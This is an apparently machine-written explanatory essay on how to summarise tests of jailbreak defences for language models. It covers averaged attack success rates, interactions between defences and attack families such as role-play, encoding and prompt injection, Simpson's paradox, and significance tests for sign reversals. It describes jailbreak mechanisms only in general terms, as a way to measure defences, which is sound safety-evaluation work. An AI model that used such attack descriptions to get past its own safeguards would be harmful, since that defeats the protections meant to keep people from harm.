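# Averaged safety scores and interactions in the testing of jailbreak defences

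## What an averaged safety score measures

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as help with a violent crime. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use the word for a prompt crafted to get past those safeguards. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of cybersecurity techniques, also includes attacks that alter the model's weights or safety mechanisms. A jailbreak defence is any measure meant to stop such attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defences by when they act. Developers can train the model further, screen the incoming prompt with a guard model, rewrite the prompt or add a safety instruction to it, steer the model while it writes, have another model revise the answer, or block the finished answer.

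People who test a jailbreak defence usually summarise its effect as the average change in how often attacks succeed. That average can be near zero, or favour the defence, even when the defence helps against some kinds of attack and makes others more likely to succeed. There are three main views on how to summarise such results.

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Role-play attacks wrap the request in a story or give the model a character to play. Encoding attacks disguise the wording of the request, and tool poisoning plants instructions in material that an AI agent gets from its tools. The family is separate from the topic of the request, and any mechanism can be used with any harmful request. Maple and colleagues classify the harm a response might do (weapons, hate, privacy) separately from the attacker's mechanism.

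The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. A lower ASR is safer. The judge may be a person, a keyword list or another language model, and the choice greatly affects the score. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks written in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on). Keyword matching gave a mean ASR of 96.0%, while a model judge following a published scoring guide gave 2.7%.

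An attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how a study counts successes. Some studies count a harmful request as a success if any one of many tries works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that allowed one attack method 392 sampled responses per request and its rival only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the two rates measured different things. In the paper's account, an ASR estimates a probability that has a definite value only once someone has fixed what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and the conditions the attacker works under.

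To see what a defence does, a tester runs every attack family twice, once with the defence off and once with it on, using the same prompts, judge and number of tries. Statisticians call the two conditions arms. Each family gives two success rates, so ten families give twenty.

### Simple effects, the main effect and the interaction

Write ASR_k(off) and ASR_k(on) for the success rates of family k in the two arms. The simple effect of the defence on that family is the difference between them, in percentage points:

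d_k = ASR_k(on) − ASR_k(off)

A negative d_k means that the defence helped. The main effect is the average of the simple effects under stated weights:

main effect = Σ w_k d_k

Here w_k is the share of family k in the attack mix, and the shares add up to 1. The interaction between two families is the difference between their simple effects, d_1 − d_2. It is zero when the defence has the same effect on both.

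Suppose a defence halves the success rate of role-play attacks and doubles that of encoding attacks.

| Attack family | ASR, defence off | ASR, defence on | Simple effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Encoding | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

The interaction is −20 − 20 = −40 points. Reading down the table gives the same figure, because role-play succeeds 20 points more often than encoding with the defence off and 20 points less often with it on. The defence helps against role-play and hurts against encoding, so this is a sign-reversing interaction, also called a qualitative or crossover interaction. The main effect depends on the mix of attack families.

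| Role-play / encoding mix | ASR, defence off | ASR, defence on | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 / 20 | 36% | 24% | −12 points |
| 50 / 50 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 20 / 80 | 24% | 36% | +12 points |

The model, the defence and the success rates within each family are the same in all three rows. Changing only the mix of prompts turns a 12-point gain into a 12-point loss.

If w is the share of role-play prompts, the main effect is −20w + 20(1 − w), or 20 − 40w. The interaction is the slope of that line, so moving ten percent of the prompts from encoding to role-play shifts the average effect by 4 points. Without an interaction, the line would be flat and the mix would not affect the average. When the simple effects differ in size but not in sign, as with −30 and −10, the mix changes the size of the average benefit but cannot turn it into a harm.

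The same issue arises outside AI, in conjoint experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. Researchers often report the average effect of changing one attribute. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines that average over the joint distribution of all the other attributes, so a different distribution gives a different quantity. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes uniform weights as the traditional choice and offers the distribution found in the sample as an alternative. A tester who pools every jailbreak attempt into a single rate is using the sample distribution, perhaps without noticing, so each family of jailbreaks counts in proportion to its number of prompts.

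An equal-weight average is only as neutral as the list of attacks it covers. Luo and Han started from 19 attacks and scored defences by an equal-weight average over five representatives. Two of the five, making up 40% of the score, came from the group of prompts optimised against one model and then reused on another. Three other groups had one representative each. The persona group had none, because on newer models its attacks did worse than asking plainly. This selection is defensible given a limited testing budget, but a different one could have given the same defences different scores.

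Their formula also averages the percentage reduction in each attack's success rate, whereas the main effect defined above averages changes in percentage points. In the role-play and encoding example, it would average a 50% reduction and a 100% increase to give a 25% increase, although the two changes cancel in percentage points.

### What the average can and cannot conceal

When both arms run the same prompts, the weights are the same in both, and the change in the overall ASR is exactly Σ w_k d_k. This is a weighted average of the simple effects, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the defence helps against every family, the overall ASR must fall.

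An improvement in the average proves only that the defence helped against at least one attack family. If a defence cuts the success rate by 5 points in nine of ten equally weighted families and raises it by 40 points in the tenth, the average change is (−45 + 40) / 10 = −0.5 points, which counts as a slight improvement.

The benchmark by Maple and colleagues provides a real example of the same arithmetic, although it varied the attack rather than a defence. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven subject areas, to eight models with publicly available weights, first in plain form and then transformed by jailbreak attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase of 7.57 points is the equal-weight average of eleven simple effects, one per subject, which range from +15.11 points for violent crimes to −2.64 for sexual content. Sexual content was the only subject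 in which the attacks made unsafe responses rarer, and the overall increase does not show this.

### Simpson's paradox needs two different mixes

Simpson's paradox cannot occur in a test that uses identical prompts in both arms. In the paradox, a trend that holds in every group vanishes or reverses once the groups are pooled, which requires the mix of groups to differ between the arms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes an example that Edward Simpson published in 1951, about a medical treatment and 52 patients. Treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Overall, though, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered, because women had lower recovery rates and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated.

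A jailbreak test can go wrong in the same way. Here the defence cuts the success rate by 10 points in both families, but the arm with the defence on includes far more role-play.

| Attack family | Successes, defence off | Successes, defence on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Encoding | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Pooled | 24 of 100 (24%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

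The pooled ASR rises by 2 points. Had both arms used the same mix, whatever that mix was, it would have fallen by 10.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states the general result as a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if every group is split between the arms in the same proportion, the overall effect stays within the range of the group effects when measured as a difference or ratio of success rates. The overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the group odds ratios, but it still cannot show an effect in the opposite direction to that in every group.

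Replaying one fixed set of prompts in both arms satisfies Pearl's proviso. Logs from a deployed system may well violate it, since attackers who find one route harder are likely to try another. How to read a table like the one above then depends on why the mix differs. If the testers happened to draw different prompts for the two arms, the figures for each family should be trusted and the pooled rise is an artefact. If the defence caused attackers to switch from encoding to role-play, and nothing else changed in the meantime, the pooled figures correctly describe what happened when the developer deployed it. Pearl makes the general point that the same numbers can warrant opposite readings, and that only causal knowledge can settle which is right.

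### Strong attacks and uneven defences

Attack families can differ in how often they succeed and in how the defence changes their success rates. Only the second difference is an interaction with the defence. In the table above, role-play succeeds 20 points more often than encoding in both arms, but the defence lowers both rates by 10 points, so the interaction is zero. Conversely, there can be an interaction even when two families succeed equally often with the defence off. If both succeed 30% of the time without it, and turning it on lowers one rate to 15% and raises the other to 45%, the interaction is −30 points.

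Two published breakdowns by family show how attacks differ in strength. Maple and colleagues found mean unsafe-response rates of 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding, direct override and perturbation attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts a collection of adversarial dialogues into seven families, with success rates from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning. Neither breakdown compares a model with a defence to the same model without it, so d_k can't be calculated from either one for any family.

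A low rate is not good evidence that safeguards held. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models give a harmless answer because they fail to decode a disguised request.

Some interactions don't involve the defence at all. Luo and Han tried persona templates on models with no added defence. On Vicuna, an older open model, the plain request succeeded for 58% of harmful goals and the three templates for 95% to 100%. On GPT-4o, the plain request succeeded for 7% and the templates for none. The templates therefore raised the success rate on Vicuna and lowered it on GPT-4o, which is a sign-reversing interaction between attack and model. This result doesn't show whether a given filter or safety prompt would do more against personas than against encodings. Finding out would require measuring both families of attack with and without the defence.

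People disagree about how to summarize those measurements. Some would report the main effect under a stated attack mix. Some would test for interactions first and average only where the simple effects are similar enough. Others would report the worst-family ASR, which is the highest attack success rate in any tested family.

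## The case for reporting one average

A developer who has tested a new filter has to decide whether to switch it on. The filter usually runs on every incoming prompt, because nobody knows in advance which prompts are attacks or which family an attack belongs to. So the developer needs to know the filter's overall effect on the attacks the system will meet, which is what the main effect measures under a stated attack mix.

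The defence that halves the success rate of role-play attacks and doubles that of encoding attacks can still reduce the total number of successes. If a system meets 10,000 attacks a month, 80% of them role-play and the rest encoding, successful role-play attacks fall from 3,200 to 1,600 and successful encoding attacks rise from 400 to 800. The total falls from 3,600 to 2,400. Readers can't see the 400 extra encoding successes in the average, as its critics object, but the average does count them, and there are still 1,200 fewer successful attacks a month overall.

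The weights can also account for severity. If each successful encoding attack did four times as much damage as a successful role-play attack, the 400 extra encoding successes would cancel the 1,600 prevented role-play successes, and a damage-weighted average would be zero.

This argument assumes that the developer can only turn the defence on or off for all prompts. If a detector could recognise encoded text and turn the defence off for it, the developer would make separate decisions for encoded and other text, and would need the defence's simple effect on each. The argument also assumes that the developer knows what mix of attacks to expect. A developer who doesn't know can still calculate an average, but has less reason to act on it.

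### A figure fixed in advance

Testing a defence against ten attack families produces ten simple effects, and a developer who chooses which to report after seeing the results can often find a flattering one. If the ten tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false improvement, a defence that does nothing has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975^10) of showing a statistically significant improvement in at least one family. Writing down the formula for the average before the test removes the choice of which effect to report.

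The formula has to include the weights, because they can determine whether the average shows a gain or a loss. A developer who chooses them after testing keeps most of the freedom the average was supposed to remove.

A developer who holds this view can still publish the rate for each family in an appendix. But its supporters resist drawing conclusions from those rates, and the classic reason comes from medicine. In the ISIS-2 trial, reported in *The Lancet* in 1988, a random half of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin for a month and the rest received placebo tablets. Over five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group died of vascular causes, against 11.8% of the placebo group.

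The investigators then split the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard error of 13 points, and to lower the odds by 28% among those born under the other ten signs, with a standard error of 5. Taken at face value, this is an interaction in which aspirin harms patients born under two signs and helps the rest. The investigators included the analysis to show how easily subgroup results can mislead, and they held that the overall result was the better guide for every sign.

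An ordinary test for an interaction would not have caught the mistake. The two effects differ by 37 points, with a standard error of about 14 (the square root of 13² + 5²), so the gap is roughly 2.7 standard errors, well past the usual threshold of 1.96. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and nobody had a reason to single out Gemini and Libra before seeing the deaths. Corrections for multiple tests are meant for this situation, but they make real interactions harder to find.

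The analogy with jailbreaks is limited, because star signs have no plausible connection with aspirin, whereas a filter that looks for dangerous words has an obvious reason to do worse on encoded text. This is a reason to expect the filter to help less against encoded attacks, but there is less reason to expect it to make them succeed more often. An unexplained reversal in one family of attacks therefore still deserves some of the suspicion given to the star-sign result.

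### Why experimenters expect main effects to be larger

People who design experiments with many factors often rely on the sparsity-of-effects principle, which is that only a few effects matter much, and that these are usually main effects and low-order interactions (those that involve few factors). A defence that works better on role-play than on encoding shows a two-factor interaction. If the size of that difference also depended on the language of the prompt, there would be a three-factor interaction, and under the principle important ones are very rare.

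The principle supports reporting one average less strongly than it first seems to. It is a good reason not to investigate every combination of defence, attack family, language and model. Under the principle, main effects generally rank ahead of interactions, but two-factor interactions, such as the one between defence and attack family, may well matter too.

The principle also assumes that the experiment is not near an optimum. Near an optimum, small changes have main effects close to zero, so interactions can be larger than the main effects. A developer who has spent months tuning a safety prompt for the lowest average ASR and is now comparing slight variants of it could be in roughly this position. Further changes would do little on average, but could still help against one attack family at the expense of another.

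### The 16-times rule

Even a real interaction may require too large a sample to measure. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman gets the figure of 16 by combining a calculation about standard errors with an assumption about how large interactions tend to be.

Suppose a tester runs two attack families with the defence off and on, which makes four cells, and sends n prompts in each cell. If the ASR is near 30%, a single response has a variance of about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the success rate in a cell has a variance of 0.21/n. The rest follows from adding and averaging:

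- A simple effect is the difference between two cells, so its variance is 2 × 0.21/n.
- The main effect is half the sum of two simple effects, so its variance is 0.21/n.
- The interaction is the difference between two simple effects, so its variance is 4 × 0.21/n.

When the cells have equal sizes and similar variances, the estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the main effect, and so twice the standard error. This holds whatever the true effects are.

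Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. For a main effect of −10 points, that means an interaction of 5 points, with simple effects of −7.5 and −12.5. Because the interaction also has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many prompts.

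Testers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance that a real effect of the expected size will reach statistical significance. That requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four estimates in five land beyond it. The number of prompts per cell is then:

main effect of 10 points: n = 2.8² × 0.21 / 0.10² ≈ 165

interaction of 5 points: n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.21 / 0.05² ≈ 2,630

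Over the four cells, the tester needs about 660 responses for the main effect and more than 10,500 for the interaction.

A tester who stops at 165 per cell has only about a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction. At that sample size the interaction has a standard error of about 7 points, so an estimate has to exceed 14 points to be significant. Gelman simulated this case and found that the significant estimates were on average more than three times too large. A tester who detects the 5-point interaction will therefore typically report an ASR interaction of about 17 points.

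For years, psychologists have been running studies that are unlikely to detect interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, an article in a psychology methods journal, examined 159 studies from recent papers in influential journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

Adding families without increasing the budget makes the breakdown even noisier. If those 660 responses are spread over ten families, each cell gets 33. The equal-weight average is as precise as before, but the simple effect for a single family now has a standard error of about 11 points. If the defence truly lowered the ASR by 10 points in every family, the measured ASR would still rise in about two of the ten by chance. A developer who took those two rises as real might withhold a defence that worked against every family.

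These figures assume separate prompts in every cell. Running each prompt both with and without the defence usually reduces the noise, because an unusually easy request tends to be easy in both conditions. In the psychology article's simulations, switching to this kind of arrangement, called a mixed design, raised the power to detect interactions by 75% without a larger sample. But pairing also makes the estimate of the main effect more precise, so the interaction can remain as hard to measure relative to the main effect as it was before.

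### Reversals are easier to detect than the rule suggests

The factor of 16 depends heavily on the half-size assumption. When a reader asked what justified that assumption, Gelman called it a useful starting point and agreed that much depends on the application. In a later explanation of the rule, he works through cases in which the interaction is larger. The table expresses those cases in terms of ASR and adds one in which the effect reverses.

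| Simple effects, in points | Main effect | Interaction | Prompts per cell to detect the main effect | Prompts per cell to detect the interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −7.5 and −12.5 | −10 | 5 | 165 | 2,630 |
| −5 and −15 | −10 | 10 | 165 | 660 |
| 0 and −20 | −10 | 20 | 165 | 165 |
| +10 and −10 | 0 | 20 | no main effect to detect | 165 |

In the last row, the defence helps against one family as much as it hurts against the other. The average effect is therefore zero however many prompts the tester sends, but 165 prompts per cell are enough to show that the two effects differ. A test designed to detect a 10-point main effect would also need 165 per cell, so it would already be large enough to detect this difference.

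This point applies to any reversal between two equally weighted families. When the two simple effects have opposite signs, the interaction (the gap between them) is the sum of their sizes, and the main effect (their average) is less than half that sum. The interaction is therefore more than twice the main effect, but its standard error is only twice as large, so detecting the reversal never takes more prompts than detecting the main effect. The 16-times rule applies to defences that help everywhere by somewhat different amounts, and the average is a fair summary of those.

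However, two effects can differ without either being harmful, as in the third row, where the interaction is 20 points and there is no harm. To establish that a 10-point rise in one family is real, the tester has to test that simple effect by itself, which takes about 330 prompts per cell. Smaller harms take far more prompts. If a defence lowers one family by 12 points and raises the other by 2, about 340 prompts per cell will show that the effects differ, but confirming the 2-point rise would take more than 8,000. A supporter of the average can fairly say that such a small harm should not hold up a defence that does so much good elsewhere, at least where the two families are about equally common and equally dangerous.

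Gelman advises researchers to stop looking for statistically significant interactions in studies that can barely detect a main effect, and to accept a lot of uncertainty about how effects vary. This doesn't mean ignoring interactions or assuming that they are zero. Gelman is especially critical of researchers who fail to find the main effect they expected and then use an interaction to rescue the study. A developer would be doing the same thing by finding that a filter does nothing on average and then announcing that it works against persona attacks. But when the effect is zero in one group and large in the other, Gelman would rather describe the two groups separately and sees little need to average them. The reason to describe them separately is even stronger when the effect is positive in one group and negative in the other.

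### What benchmarks and developers publish

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, turns an average into a grade. Maple and colleagues take the share of a system's responses that violate the assessment standard, S, and divide it by the same share for a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

The reference system is the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests. It is also the reference for attacks, so each system receives a safety grade and a jailbreak-resistance grade on the same scale.

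| Grade | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 and below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

If the automated judge is too strict with every system, some of that error cancels when the benchmark divides one system's rate by another's. Maple and colleagues use this to defend the relative grades despite the judge's errors, though they accept that errors that vary by attack or system may not cancel.

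The grade depends on the mix of attacks because the average does. Suppose the reference system fails 20% of the time against both role-play and encoding. With an 80/20 mix, the defence from the earlier example lowers the overall rate from 36% to 24%, so S* falls from 1.8 to 1.2 and the grade improves from Fair to Good. With a 20/80 mix, the same defence worsens the grade from Good to Fair. With equal shares, the rate is 30% with or without the defence, so the grade doesn't change.

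In the benchmark, each of the eleven attacks supplies roughly one eleventh of a system's attack responses, so the average weights the attacks almost equally. It may not weight attack families equally, because a family with two attacks counts about twice as much as a family with one. The published rates by attack category are averages over all eight systems, and the benchmark keeps the identities of the attacks secret so that developers can't train for them. Someone who expects a different mix of attacks therefore can't use those rates to recalculate a particular system's grade.

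AI companies report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and often headline one figure or one verdict. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare two models, so they don't measure the effect of a single defence. They also don't show how the failures were distributed. The remaining 8.5% could be spread evenly over the test set, or the model could have complied with 85% of the requests in a family that made up a tenth of the set and refused everything else.

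OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more detailed than its headline, with separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Each of these broad types of attack could contain several families.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), the card's opening summary reports that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with saying so plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. As a headline, "regressions" gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it could mean a decline against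 every jailbreak family or only a few.

Anthropic's headline claim for Claude Fable 5.1, stated in the model's *System Card* (2026), is that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is closer to reporting the worst case than an average, because one such jailbreak would have made the statement false however well the model resisted everything else. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised resistance to attacks on AI agents as broadly comparable to that of two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It also highlighted one score, the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the card for the current model, Claude Fable 5.2, treats prompt injection against AI agents separately from general safeguards and harmlessness.

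An older Anthropic card, from February 2026, came closer to publishing simple effects. VentureBeat reported that it gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent, by number of attempts and with and without safeguards. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking enabled, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of 21.5 points. If readers had both figures for every attack family, they could calculate an average for the mix of attacks they expect to face.

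## The case for testing interactions before summarising

A tester who has each attack family's success rate with and without a defence can calculate the defence's simple effect on each family. Before deciding whether to average these effects, many statisticians would test whether they differ. If they do, especially if some are negative and others positive, the tester should report them separately and treat any average as a description of one particular mix of attacks.

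### The principle of marginality

Test results can be set out in a table with a row for each attack family, one column for the defence off and one for it on, and the averages in the margins. The averages can be worked out from the cells, but not the other way round. In *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, Nelder (1977) called main effects marginal to the interaction in this sense. Nelder concluded that analysts should fit the main effects first, then see whether the interaction adds anything, and should never test a main effect while keeping the interaction in the model. Nelder contended that a model with a real interaction and a main effect of exactly zero was "of no practical interest".

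The defence that lowers the success rate of role-play attacks by 20 points and raises that of encoding attacks by 20 shows the problem with such a model. The defence's main effect is zero only when the two families make up equal shares of the test prompts, so a tester can change whether it has a main effect by adding more prompts of one kind.

Software can also set the weights without reporting them. When Nelder read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in 1976, Murray Aitkin described a survey that classified people by sex and religion, with groups of unequal size. Four programs had given different answers for the same data, with the variation attributed to sex ranging from 11.17 to 43.58. A jailbreak test with 300 role-play prompts and 40 encoded ones could have the same problem.

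Others at the discussion objected that people often need the average even when there is a large interaction. John Tukey imagined a confectioner that can sell only one of two flavours. Men and women may disagree sharply about them, but the firm wants to know which will sell better in total. James Frane and Robert Jennrich gave the example of two laboratories that must share one chemical analyser. They should buy the machine that is cheaper overall, even if each laboratory would do better with a different one. A developer who can only switch a filter on or off for everybody is in the same position.

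Nelder largely accepted this. The rule was about finding a model that fits the data. Once the tester has a model that includes the interaction, the tester can legitimately use it to predict a weighted average, with weights that may differ from those in the sample. Nelder doubted that a significance test was any use at that stage, and asked why the laboratories shouldn't simply buy the machine that minimised their costs.

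So a weighted average does answer a question, provided its weights are stated. People who want to test interactions first reply that safety reports seldom state the weights and hardly ever defend them. They base this more on a few examples, such as OpenAI's headline refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, than on a count. When the weights aren't stated, the simple effects are the only figures readers can apply to their own situation.

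### Significant in one family, not in another

Suppose a tester analyses each attack family separately and finds that the defence significantly lowers the success rate of role-play attacks but has no significant effect on encoding attacks. These results don't establish that the defence works on role-play but not on encoding.

Andrew Gelman set out the arithmetic in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In his example, one experiment gives an estimate of 25 and another gives 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant (p = 0.012), while the second is only one standard error from zero. But the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. If these were reductions in ASR, the data would be compatible with a defence that works equally well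 on both families. Gelman and Stern (2006) made the same point in a journal article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

The problem also arises when p-values are far from the threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. These correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they came from two equally precise experiments, the gap between the estimates would again be about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

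Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which researchers compared two effects and could have made this mistake. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 did not. A further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience contained at least 25 cases of the error and no correct tests. In roughly a third of the erroneous cases in the main sample, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant. They couldn't tell in the rest.

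The shortcut of comparing verdicts can also miss a real interaction. Suppose a defence lowers one family's score by 12 points and raises another's by 12, each with a standard error of 7. Each effect is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant, so a tester who compares verdicts would conclude that the defence does nothing on either family. But the difference between the two effects is 24 points with a standard error of 9.9, or 2.4 standard errors, which is significant.

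If the tester ran the same prompts in both arms, error bars on a chart won't show whether there is an interaction either. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues note that when the same subjects are measured repeatedly, the error bar on each condition leaves out the correlation between conditions. Readers need the standard error of each simple effect, d_k.

### Do the simple effects differ at all?

Write s_k for the standard error of d_k. With separate prompts in each arm, s_k² is the sum of the two arms' variances, each p(1 − p)/n. Cochran's Q measures how far the simple effects are scattered around their average, relative to the scatter that noise alone would cause:

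d̄ = Σ(d_k / s_k²) / Σ(1 / s_k²)

Q = Σ (d_k − d̄)² / s_k²

The average d̄ gives more weight to families that the tester measured more precisely. It is used only for the test and is not the main effect under a stated attack mix. If the defence has the same true effect on all K families, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so a value well above K − 1 is evidence that the effects differ. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, use Q as the standard test for an interaction. With two families, Q is the squared difference between the two estimated effects, divided by the variance of that difference.

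Testing for an interaction does not require the raw data. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (2025) uses Q to approximate the missing interaction test for medical trials that published only an estimate and a 95% confidence interval for each subgroup. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. A reader could do the same with any safety report that gave simple effects and their 95% confidence intervals.

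Q can also show whether the families are sensible groupings. In *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026) work through ten hypothetical trials of a blood-pressure drug, four at a low dose and six at a high dose. The total Q of 18.23 splits into 4.63 within the two dose groups and 13.60 between them, so dose accounts for most of the variation. A tester with eleven attacks in five families could split Q the same way. A large share within families would mean that the defence works differently against attacks in the same family.

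Logistic regression offers another route to the same question. It models the log-odds of a successful attack, where p is the success rate and D is 1 when the defence is on and 0 when it is off:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bD + c_k + e_k D

One family is the reference, with c and e set to zero. For any other family k, c_k measures how much stronger or weaker it is than the reference, and e_k measures how much the defence's effect on it differs from the effect on the reference. In the role-play and encoding example, the defence multiplies the odds of success by 0.375 for role-play (from 40:60 to 20:80) and by 2.67 for encoding. With role-play as the reference, e for encoding is log(2.67 / 0.375), or 1.96.

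To test for an interaction, the tester fits the model with and without the e terms. If the terms aren't needed, twice the gain in log-likelihood from including them roughly follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) say that comparing fits is essentially how statisticians detect interactions in general.

The two tests can disagree, because effects that are equal in log-odds can differ in percentage points. If a defence cuts the success rate of one attack family from 40% to 20% and of another from 8% to 3.2%, the odds ratio is about the same in both, so the logistic model needs no interaction term. But the reductions are 20 and 4.8 percentage points. Berrington de González and Cox observe that public health researchers may prefer the probability scale, where a difference gives the number of people at risk directly. A developer counting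 successful attacks has the same reason to prefer percentage points.

Both methods have trouble with families that almost never succeed. If neither arm has any successes, the usual formula makes s_k zero and Q can't be calculated. If only one arm has none, the logistic estimate is infinite. Ordinary logistic regression also assumes that responses are independent. They aren't if each prompt appears in both arms, so the model then needs an extra term for the prompt.

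### Do they differ in sign?

Neither test accounts for where zero lies. Each of the four cases below has two families, and every simple effect has a standard error of 5 points, about what 165 prompts per cell would give.

| Simple effects, in points | Cochran's Q (critical value 3.84) | Gail–Simon statistic (critical value 2.71) | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 and −8 | 0.08 | 0 | No sign of a difference |
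| −20 and −2 | 6.48 | 0 | Differ in size |
| −12 and +6 | 6.48 | 1.44 | Differ; reversal not established |
| −9 and +9 | 6.48 | 3.24 | Differ in sign |

Q is the same in the last three rows because the gap is always 18 points, but the three results are very different for a developer. The third column contains a statistic that the biostatisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon proposed in 1985. According to *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020), theirs is the most widely used test of sign reversal.

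To calculate it, divide each simple effect by its standard error and square the result. Add up these squares for the families that the defence appears to help, add them up separately for the families it appears to hurt, and take the smaller sum:

G = min( Σ_helped (d_k / s_k)², Σ_hurt (d_k / s_k)² )

There would be no reversal if the true effect were zero in every family that looks hurt, or zero in every family that looks helped. The smaller sum, G, measures how far the data are, in squared standard errors, from whichever of these two possibilities fits them better. If all the estimates have the same sign, G is zero.

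SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the p-value as

p = Σ (1 − F_h(G)) × B(h; K − 1, 0.5), summed over h = 1, …, K − 1

Here F_h is the cumulative chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom, and B is the probability of exactly h heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The coin tosses come from the case that is hardest to distinguish from a reversal, in which a defence helps enormously against one family and has no effect on the other K − 1. Each of those K − 1 estimates looks harmful half the time by chance. If h of them do, the sum of their squared ratios follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom, and the formula averages over the possible values of h.

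Setting p to 0.05 and solving for G gives the critical values. The corresponding values for Q stand beside them.

| Number of families | Gail–Simon, 5% level | Cochran's Q, 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.71 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 4.23 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 9.49 |

The test's threshold for two families, 2.71, is 1.645 squared. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) gives the equivalent rule that the two estimates must have opposite signs and both be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. This is why the last row of the four cases counts as a reversal, although each effect, at 1.8 standard errors, would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. The lower threshold is safe because both effects have to exceed it. If the defence has no effect on either family, the test raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time, not 5%.

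The formula assumes that the estimates for different families are independent. They may not be if the tester uses the same harmful requests in every kind of attack, since an easy request could then affect several estimates at once. Miller and colleagues found that, for two groups, the 1.64 threshold remains valid for any positive correlation and for negative correlations down to about −0.75.

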